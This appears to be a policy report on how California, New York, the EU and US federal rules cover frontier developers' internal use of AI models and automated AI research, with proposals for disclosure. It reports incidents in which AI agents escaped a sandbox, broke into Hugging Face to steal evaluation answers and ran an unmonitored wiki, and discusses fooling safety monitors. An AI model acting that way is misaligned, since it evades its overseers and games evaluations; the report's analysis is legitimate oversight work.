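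The quarterly summaries are the closest thing in California law to a regular report on unreleased models, but few people can read them. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law does not apply to the summaries. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly digest of incidents, which doesn't have to mention the summaries.

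Kwon and Casper's statement that California may forward "reports" to other agencies makes the clause sound broader than it is. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of what they learn about internal use. They argue that if the reports reveal surprising developments in AI research, federal officials are best placed to act on them.

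According to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025), late amendments to the bill removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

The summaries may also contain little about automated research. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Making research ten times faster does not by itself meet this definition. A careful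 developer might still discuss it, because faster research could produce a model that evades control, but a less careful one could truthfully report that its agents are well supervised and leave out how many experiments they launch.

The duty also covers only a summary of "any assessment". Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires reports on risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to do fewer or weaker ones. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring companies to explain in their frameworks how they assess risk from internal use, but it does not specify what an assessment must examine.

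Two definitions narrow the law further. SB 53 applies only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, a threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach, according to Kaplan. The revenue test excludes a developer that is funded by investors and sells nothing. Such a company could use a very capable model for years and have to report only critical safety incidents to California, even though outsiders have the least other information about developers with no products. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions.

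### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. Kwon and Casper read its provisions on internal use as nearly identical to California's, including the confidential quarterly summaries. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act has no whistleblower protections of its own, and it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

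New York requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew their registration every two years. California has no such register. Officials can learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are running internally or what the models can do.

Illinois has followed with SB 315. According to Arnold and Llerena, it defines a critical safety incident exactly as California and New York do, so an event excluded by one state's definition is excluded by all three.

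### Two readings of the European rules

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet its requirements. The European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since August 2026. Whether any of this applies to a model that its developer never sells is disputed.

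Kwon and Casper follow *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* in favouring a broad reading of the Act. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Its rules for general-purpose models mention only placing a model on the market, but Recital 97 adds that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A research agent is a model with tools and access to a company's computers, so it would normally count as such a system.

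A narrower reading relies on Article 55, which sets safety duties for the most capable models. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that these duties begin once a model is on the market. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties by itself, so OpenAI could argue that Article 55 did not apply.

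The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The news service MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to change the law to cover models still in testing. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. Kwon and Casper think this exemption covers only work done before any use of a model, and that the separate exemption for systems built solely for scientific research does not cover improving commercial models.

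The broad reading seems better for a model that a company's staff or agents rely on every day, but it is harder to apply to a model used only in experiments. A developer could also use a model only in its American offices and argue that it had never put the model into service in Europe.

If Recital 97 treats an internally used model as marketed, its developer should have to give regulators a detailed report on it. Kwon and Casper write that regulators get only a general description of company policy for internal models, because the code requires detailed model reports only when a developer places a model on the market. That conclusion does not fit their own reading of the recital very well. The broad reading would give European officials much more information than Kwon and Casper suggest, whereas the narrow one would give them almost none.

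Incident reports have produced some information in practice. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be, and notes that OpenAI did inform European regulators. TNW describes a second case, in which OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and exchanged about 18,000 posts there. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. Outside researchers discovered the agents, which no monitoring system had caught.

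Developers who sign the code have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. TNW notes that the wiki case had no obvious deadline, because nobody had shown that it caused harm. Steady progress in automated research would be even less likely to count as a reportable incident, since everything would be working as the company intended.

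### Federal access before release

The federal framework covers releases. According to Lawfare, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and did not let them return until July. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

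Even under a strict version of this system, officials would see a model late. With GPT-4's six-month lag between internal use and release, a 30-day window before release would have opened about five months after staff started using the model. With Mythos Preview's lag of at least six weeks, the window would have opened at least 12 days after staff started using it. A model used only inside the company would not become due for inspection at all.

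How much officials learn from the framework is secret. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not release details of how it works. Duball reported on 2 October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that companies were beginning to adopt a separate, self-regulatory safety framework that President Donald Trump had laid out.

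A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request, though officials would have to know which developers to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody.

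### A model that improves every week

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses that all these regimes share to some degree: unclear scope, assessment at single points in time, and unequal information between companies and regulators. How much each one matters can be seen in the case of Birch, the hypothetical developer whose agents choose and launch its experiments. Suppose Birch is a Californian company that earns $1 billion a year from an old chatbot. All its agents run on one newer model, which Birch never sells and trains a little further every week.

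Whether California's SB 53 covers this model depends on its total training compute, which only Birch can calculate. The law counts the original training run and any later training of the same model. If the first run took 6 × 10^25 operations and finished at the start of January, and each weekly update adds 10^24, the total passes the law's threshold of 10^26 with the 41st update, in October. Until then, Birch does not have to provide a summary about the model, even if the model has been running most of the company's research since spring. If Birch instead trained a new model from scratch every few months, using the previous model's outputs as training data, the count would probably restart at zero each time.

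Once the model qualifies, the duties in California's law to manage internal risks and to send summaries apply to any amount of internal use. Kwon and Casper object that the law never defines "extensively", which they treat as the threshold for regulating internal use. But the word applies only to the review of risk assessments that a company must carry out before deciding to use a model widely. New York's law has the same wording, so the same should be true there.

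Timing is a more serious problem. Birch's model would be updated weekly, so each quarterly summary would describe one version and leave out the next 12. If the model improved at Anthropic's recent rate of 29 index points a year, each update would add about half a point, less than the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Over a quarter, the updates would add about seven points, nearly as much as the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

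Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that its developer assesses in January and then changes daily through February. Each change is too small to count as material by the developer's own criteria, so the developer discloses nothing until the next quarterly summary. SB 53 would require even less of Birch, because it ties disclosures about modified models to deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party. Even a large improvement in February would not require an early report. Lending the model to an outside evaluator like METR wouldn't count as deployment, though the evaluator is a third party.

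Europe's code handles timing better, though it may not apply to Birch. It requires a developer to update its model report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined the earlier case for the model's safety. Giving the model more tools or more inference compute can trigger an update. But the developer judges whether changes meet that threshold. Birch would notice the seven-point gain if it compared each version with the one it last reported on, but it might never find a material change if it compared each version with the previous week's.

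Even if the scope were clear and the reports frequent, officials would still know less than developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of assessments but not the underlying data, and neither gives officials a way to check the summaries. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same criticism in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

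Kwon and Casper also write that a regulator needs facts such as a model's training compute and uses to know whether a law applies to a company, but often cannot demand them until it has established that the law does apply. If Birch stopped training its model at 9 × 10^25 operations, California would have no report and no obvious reason to ask for one. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors, by contrast, work inside power plants and can see monitoring data in real time, and drug companies must submit detailed plans to regulators before they test a new drug on people.

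Birch could therefore currently comply with all four sets of rules without telling any government how many of its experiments its agents had launched. This mostly supports the fourth premise. But once the model passed California's threshold, a few state officials would know that Birch was using a powerful model internally and what the company thought of the risks. Birch could be penalised for a false or misleading statement in the summary, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

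### SB 53 after a year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, looks at how to put SB 53 into practice. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and on government to check their claims. A year after it passed, important choices were still open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive.

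The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step, but concludes that California must improve its ability to evaluate AI systems and get enough information about serious incidents. It also says the state should respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. One of its authors has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which has duties under the law, and another has joined Anthropic, which the law regulates.

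The Hugging Face break-in was the law's first major test. Arnold and Llerena write that OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with its usual safety filters off. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the evaluation.

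SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth has three conditions: a model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to defeat its controls, this must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions might be met but the third would be difficult to satisfy. The state concluded that the break-in fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

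Even if the break-in had been reportable, officials would have learned little from the report. The law requires a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. Much of what the public knows about the break-in came from OpenAI's voluntary account, which left open questions such as how secure the sandbox was and how quickly the company noticed the escape.

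OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security and risks of its models, Duball reports. A subpoena can obtain much more information than a quarterly summary provides. But Bonta had a reason to investigate because the break-in had damaged another company and become public. Birch's research could go on for years without giving an attorney general such a reason.

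California may add new requirements. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, more openness about automated AI research, and a state power to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). None of these recommendations is law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

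California's recent auditing laws don't fill the gap in the meantime. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 sets up a system of government-approved auditors that developers may use, and that AB 1405 will make AI auditors register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An earlier start would usually need a two-thirds vote in the Legislature or action by the governor. A Justice Department task force is also challenging state AI laws, including California's.

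Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* says that no specific legal constraints govern what companies do with AI systems produced by recursive self-improvement, but it opposes imposing standards yet because policymakers may not be able to design good ones. This objection is stronger against technical standards than against disclosure requirements, since disclosure could help officials learn what to require.

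### What securities law brings out

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must describe its business and its risks in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue if the filing misstates or omits material facts, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable investor. This requirement has already made more information about automated research public than SB 53's confidential summaries can.

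In the October 2026 filing where it warned of dramatically accelerated progress, Anthropic also reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Such figures are more useful when a company is legally liable for them. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 remark by Amodei that AI was generating about 90% of Anthropic's code, yet the company's own essay put the share at more than 80% in May 2026. The two figures may measure different things, since AI-generated code need not end up in the company's codebase. A figure in a filing has to withstand lawyers' questions about exactly what it measures, although Anthropic's investors may still have trouble comparing it with earlier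 figures.

Neither number in the filing measures how much of the research AI does. Code output per engineer rose more than 45-fold, while METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. An agent that writes 90% of the code may be running experiments that people chose or experiments it chose itself. Securities law gives a developer little reason to say which, because investors mainly need to know what the company can earn.

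Private developers are exempt, and the law also applies unevenly to public ones. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is public and must report to investors every quarter. But its advertising and cloud businesses are so large that news important to investors in a company that only develops AI may be immaterial to Alphabet's investors. If Birch belonged to a similar company, its parent might have no duty to mention the research model.

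### Employees who speak out

Kwon and Casper conclude that people inside a company may be the only reliable source of information about violations, so their legal protection is important. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain reports or using contracts to prevent those reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

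The protection is fairly strong for people who qualify. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one. In most cases they must tell their officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter.

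But few people qualify, because the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow eligibility to late amendments. The engineer who supervises the research agents at Birch would know best how much of the work the agents did, but would probably not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law. It would not help an engineer who simply wanted officials to know that agents were running research, because that breaks no law.

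A dispute at OpenAI shows that it can matter a great deal whom an employee talks to. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Balesni co-wrote Apollo Research's 2025 report on internal deployment. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

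The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and responded that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company can have good reason to restrict sensitive information, even from a trusted evaluator, but it can also use such a rule as a pretext for removing critics. SB 53 might not settle the matter even if the three were covered employees. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and covered colleagues with the power to investigate or correct a problem. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so a safety researcher who told METR how many experiments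 a company's agents had launched could not rely on that protection.

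## Which facts about internal use developers could publish

Birch could send California an accurate summary every quarter without mentioning who runs its experiments, but it could also choose to publish that. To distinguish automated self-improvement from ordinary research, a disclosure would have to show who decides what to try next, whether the results go into the next version of the model doing the work, and how fast new models are improving compared with earlier ones. Alder and Birch would differ most on who decides, and the pace of improvement would show whether that difference mattered yet.

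Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

### Fifteen questions for developers

Jacob Charnock and colleagues drew up the fullest list of possible disclosures in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The list has 15 questions on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

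Answers about capabilities would show how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Developers would report scores on benchmarks of AI research work, any sharp differences in ability, and the share of the company's own inference that runs on internal models. They would also explain how the models are related, such as whether one is a smaller copy trained on another's outputs, so that outsiders could trace which model influenced which. But the strongest models already score near the top of some of these benchmarks, so high scores on those would not distinguish Birch from Alder.

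The questions about usage come closest to distinguishing the two companies. A developer would list the tasks it gives its internal models, say whether the models usually work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them, and give the share of changes to its training code that a human expert reviews. Outsiders could then judge how large an internal accident might be. Charnock and colleagues accept that the answers could reveal how a company works, and that reporting little human oversight could attract regulators' attention.

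Even so, Birch could answer all of these questions and still look much like Alder, because none of the 15 covers who chose the experiment. Suppose that a human expert at each company reviews every change to the training code, so both report 100%. Alder's expert is checking code for an experiment a colleague designed, while Birch's is checking code for one an agent thought of, ran and recommended. Birch's agents would probably work unsteered for longer, but that wouldn't show who chose the experiment, since an agent can also spend two days on a task that a person has specified in detail.

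On safety mitigations, developers would describe how they monitor internal models and whether they have tried to fool their own monitors. Outside experts can use this information to find weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. But a detailed description of a monitor also helps an attacker, or a misbehaving model, get past it. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that companies publish how they train their models to behave well, which reveals little that would help an attacker, and share the details of their monitors only with trusted outsiders.

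The governance questions cover which uses are forbidden, who has access to the models, and how often the company revises its rules. Some companies already publish such facts. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for misbehaviour before wide internal use. Answers to the governance questions would show who could abuse a powerful model, though written rules are weak evidence of what staff and agents do. A company might also examine itself less closely if it had to publish whatever it found.

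Charnock and colleagues don't expect companies to answer everything at once, so they suggest starting with four items:

- the worrying behaviours a company watches for, and its planned response
- the differences in ability between internal and public models
- the safety measures in place
- the share of training-code changes that an expert reviews

Companies could publish the facts on the starting list at little cost or risk. But the list leaves out how long AI systems work without human steering and the share of inference that runs on internal models, which would both reveal more about automation.

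### When to report

Companies usually describe a new model in a system card published at release. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly, because a system card leaves out research that did not contribute to the released model. Stix and colleagues earlier proposed writing a system card before internal use begins and sharing it with selected officials and the staff who will use the model. They would also share the company's internal usage policy, which shows who may use its strongest systems.

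Maheshwari and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a format for reports on internal use. A developer would write a report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue that this use was safe. The report centres on a grid of two threat vectors, or sources of harm, and three risk factors. One of the vectors is an insider who abuses the model. Harm requires all three factors and at least one vector, so a developer could make its case by showing that any one factor was absent. It would fill in indicators for each of the six combinations, usually only for its most capable or riskiest internal model. The indicators on insiders would go mainly to regulators, in confidence.

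One such document could meet the requirements of California, New York and the European code of practice. But like those rules, it is mainly about danger, and if Birch's agents behaved well and its staff were trustworthy, it could fill in the whole grid without alarming anyone. Outsiders might learn more about the pace of research from the dates of the reports. Even if developers published only those dates, anyone could count how often a substantially better model came into use. Birch would have to compare each weekly version with the last one it reported on, as it would under the European code.

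### Measuring AI's share of the research

Anthropic's September 2026 measurements cover the share of AI research that AI does, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. Wheatley quotes the company as wanting to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows".

The first measurement is the most useful for telling Alder from Birch because it concerns who leads the work. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 groups, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much of it AI did, and a separate Claude graded the result from AL0 to AL5. This produced Anthropic's figures of 26% AI-led work in August and less than 1% in February. Claude collaborated on at least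 another 64% in August without leading it.

The obvious weakness is that the grader is a separate copy of Claude, which probably shares the first one's blind spots and so is not an independent judge. The records may also overstate the agent's contribution. An agent logs everything it does, while two researchers who settle a question over lunch may leave no record, so a model reading the files could credit the agent with a decision that people made.

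But a lenient grader can't easily explain the rise. If Anthropic applied the same standard in both months, the February result means that the grader wrongly rated at most about 1% of all work as "leads" that month. The August share is less certain, because by then much more of the work may have been close to the boundary between collaborating and leading. If the grader rated one in ten collaborative tasks as "leads" in August, the true share of AI-led work was about 19%.

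People could check this with little work by grading a random sample of 200 tasks, which would give the share to within about six percentage points. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to embed could do the sampling.

A single percentage also doesn't show which tasks AI leads. Agents that lead a quarter of the work could be repairing data pipelines while humans direct the research, or they could be choosing the company's next training method, which would bring them close to running the research themselves. Anthropic could publish the share of work that AI leads in each branch of its task hierarchy without describing any particular project.

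### Oversight and compute

The second measurement covers what agents do on Anthropic's systems. One monitor checks actions before they happen and can block or change them. In August it examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about 20,000 (0.002%). Another monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to a person.

The low blocking rate is reassuring only if the monitor catches most dangerous actions. If it caught one in ten, about 180,000 dangerous actions got through that month. To find out how many it catches, a company would have to plant known dangerous actions and publish how many the monitor stopped. One reason to want that figure is that METR judged in October that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

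Anthropic counted how it divided its chips between AI development and safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July. It warned that safety research's share of the chips does not directly measure the effort, because such research usually needs less compute than frontier training. One week is also a small sample, and a large training run in that week would change the result. According to Wheatley, Anthropic chose this measure partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That helps auditors, but Alder and Birch could give research the same share of their chips, and outsiders could then learn little from that share about who directs the work.

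### What pretraining loss shows about an unreleased model

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, its loss is about 1.07. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 2.9, which means that the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. A lower figure means better prediction.

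In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham write that the data covered 13 models, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Their graph also shows an internal model, which they left out of the fit. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

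Loss is useful for judging unreleased models because a company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning, safety testing or a product launch. Kaplan calls it a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Publishing it promptly could therefore remove most of the release lag for pretraining progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points to a large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. Without OpenAI's chart, outsiders would have had no measure of that second gap.

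Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve in reply, but objected to using loss alone as a limit, mainly because loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives the following AECI scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
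| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by as much as 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their losses are similar, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

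This is a serious gap for anyone trying to detect automated research. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the models became far more capable. If AI agents had invented the reinforcement learning methods of those years, an outsider tracking only the loss would have missed it.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can change the number by choosing a different training method or test format. Each company uses its own code to measure loss, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. Mowshowitz adds that the way a model divides text into tokens affects the result, and reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the bend in OpenAI's chart is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI says it had little test data.

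Developers could also manipulate a model's loss deliberately. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but subtler ones may be hard to distinguish from a legitimate change of training method. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a single test set for all companies.

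Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. This applies less to disclosure, because a company that only has to publish its loss has little reason to change its training methods, though it may still want the number to look good.

A limit could even make automated research harder to see. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in large training runs. The published loss would stay flat while Birch's agents built up a stock of unused improvements, and the company could then advance very quickly once the limit rose or it broke its promise. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as a start, preferably with restrictions on algorithmic research as well.

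Anthropic's alternative, as oaoage describes it, is to track together overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure is the most relevant to self-improvement, but Anthropic hasn't shown that its estimates are free of the judgement and disagreement that METR found in October. The company says it will share data with OpenAI and others.

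### Calls for wider disclosure

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that companies were close to automating AI research, that this carried serious risks, and that the world should have the option of slowing down.

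Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the letter gave little evidence for these claims. They found empirical support for rapid movement towards automation, but thought the case about risk rested more on qualitative arguments. Even the pace was in dispute. Anthropic's benchmarks showed a higher trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Fist and colleagues conclude that policymakers need more than open letters and companies' private studies.

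They made 23 recommendations, and the first two concern transparency. One asks companies and industry bodies to publish information relevant to trends and risks in automated AI research. The other asks Congress to require openness about risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections and the behaviour companies specify for their models. Only the voluntary recommendation clearly covers how much of the research AI does. The proposed law would extend the kind of reporting California already requires, and Birch might comply without publishing the figure that sets it apart.

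Fist and colleagues need that figure for their own plan, in which government would identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move resources towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI more widely. Applying the thresholds would require measuring the research they cover.

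METR has proposed a broader scheme for telling the public more about loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, developers would share more about their training processes and the capabilities of internal models, including models they never release. They could give the information to government, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary, depending on how sensitive it was. METR accepts that this could leak competitive information, and that a duty to disclose risks could tempt a company not to look for them.

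In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra argues, in a personal capacity, for wider publication. Nobody has settled rules for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on existing tests. An auditor can certify a company's accounts because accounting does have settled rules (the comparison is not Cotra's), but a verdict on an AI system would be mostly personal judgement. Other researchers also couldn't improve the methods without seeing the evidence. METR had a similar problem at Anthropic, where readers received the conclusions without most of the evidence.

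The most open option is an arrangement that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes as part of an agreement between the United States and China. Cotra describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). Roughly speaking, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher could see, including training code and experimental results, and could run the same experiments. Birch could not hide its agents' work. It would also have no trade secrets, so a company would have little reason to agree unless all its main rivals did.

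### What publication would cost

Companies' main worry is that rivals will learn from what they publish. Pachocki acknowledged this risk when OpenAI released its loss data, but judged a shared measure of safety to be more urgent. Anthropic published a comparable curve within weeks, although it had earlier withheld its estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's readers. These decisions suggest that companies can often accept the risk of publishing how fast they are progressing if they keep their methods secret. Competitors would still learn that some approach is working, but they would have to find out which one.

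Disclosure could also speed up a race between developers. Charnock and colleagues fear that if one developer revealed a large shift of compute towards internal research, others would feel they had to follow. Companies could reduce this effect by publishing rounded figures, or by all publishing on the same day so that no single company's figure dominated the news. Nobody has measured the effect. Secrecy would not remove the pressure to race, because companies that expect their rivals to automate already have a reason to hurry.

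False or selective figures are harder to deal with. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later use the record a published statement creates. That may discourage outright lies, but it does less to stop a company from choosing a convenient week, index or wording. Anthropic's public phrase about its speed-up, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate but vague.

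Voluntary disclosure can identify a candid Birch quite well, but it is a poor way to clear an Alder unless someone can check the records. An extension of the earlier invented example shows why. An observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is a Birch, and agents launch most experiments at 95% of Birches and 5% of Alders. If every company reports honestly, a report that people launch most experiments lowers the chance to about 1%, and a report that agents do raises it to 83%. If half of the Birches where agents launch most experiments falsely report that people do, the first report lowers the chance only to 12%, while the second still raises it to 70%.

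### Public figures and confidential reports

Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a high-level report and giving regulators or independent evaluators the sensitive details in confidence. Companies could prepare much of the public version by redacting the quarterly summaries they must already send to California and New York.

In a confidential report, a developer can be specific about a weak monitor without helping an attacker, or about a research bottleneck without guiding a competitor. But the recipients have to understand what they read. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, partly so that government can keep up with automated research. Confidentiality also keeps outside experts from noticing errors, and it leaves voters and legislators dependent on officials who may not be free to tell them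 what they have learned.

The best division is probably between results and methods. Developers could publish the share of research that AI leads, the acceleration factor on a fixed index, the date each major model entered internal use, and the loss of the newest pretrained model. If they reported these every quarter, they couldn't stop measuring when the numbers became awkward. Training methods, weaknesses in monitoring and information about insiders could go to regulators and evaluators, along with the task records needed to check the published share. Rounding that share to the nearest ten percentage points would protect most commercial secrets and still show the difference between Alder and Birch.

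## Checking how a developer's chips are used

An outsider who wants to check a developer's figure for AI-led research has to find out what its chips were doing, which is much harder than finding out that they exist. Satellite images and sales records give a rough count, and governments could also register chips and track their location. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that registers and locations are not enough unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing. A registered chip in a known building could be training a new model, answering a customer's question or running an agent that designs experiments.

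Different uses of a developer's chips look much the same from outside the building. To tell them apart, an outsider needs either the developer's records or equipment attached to the chips, their power cables or the network between them. The developer has to agree in both cases, unless a law gives inspectors the right to enter.

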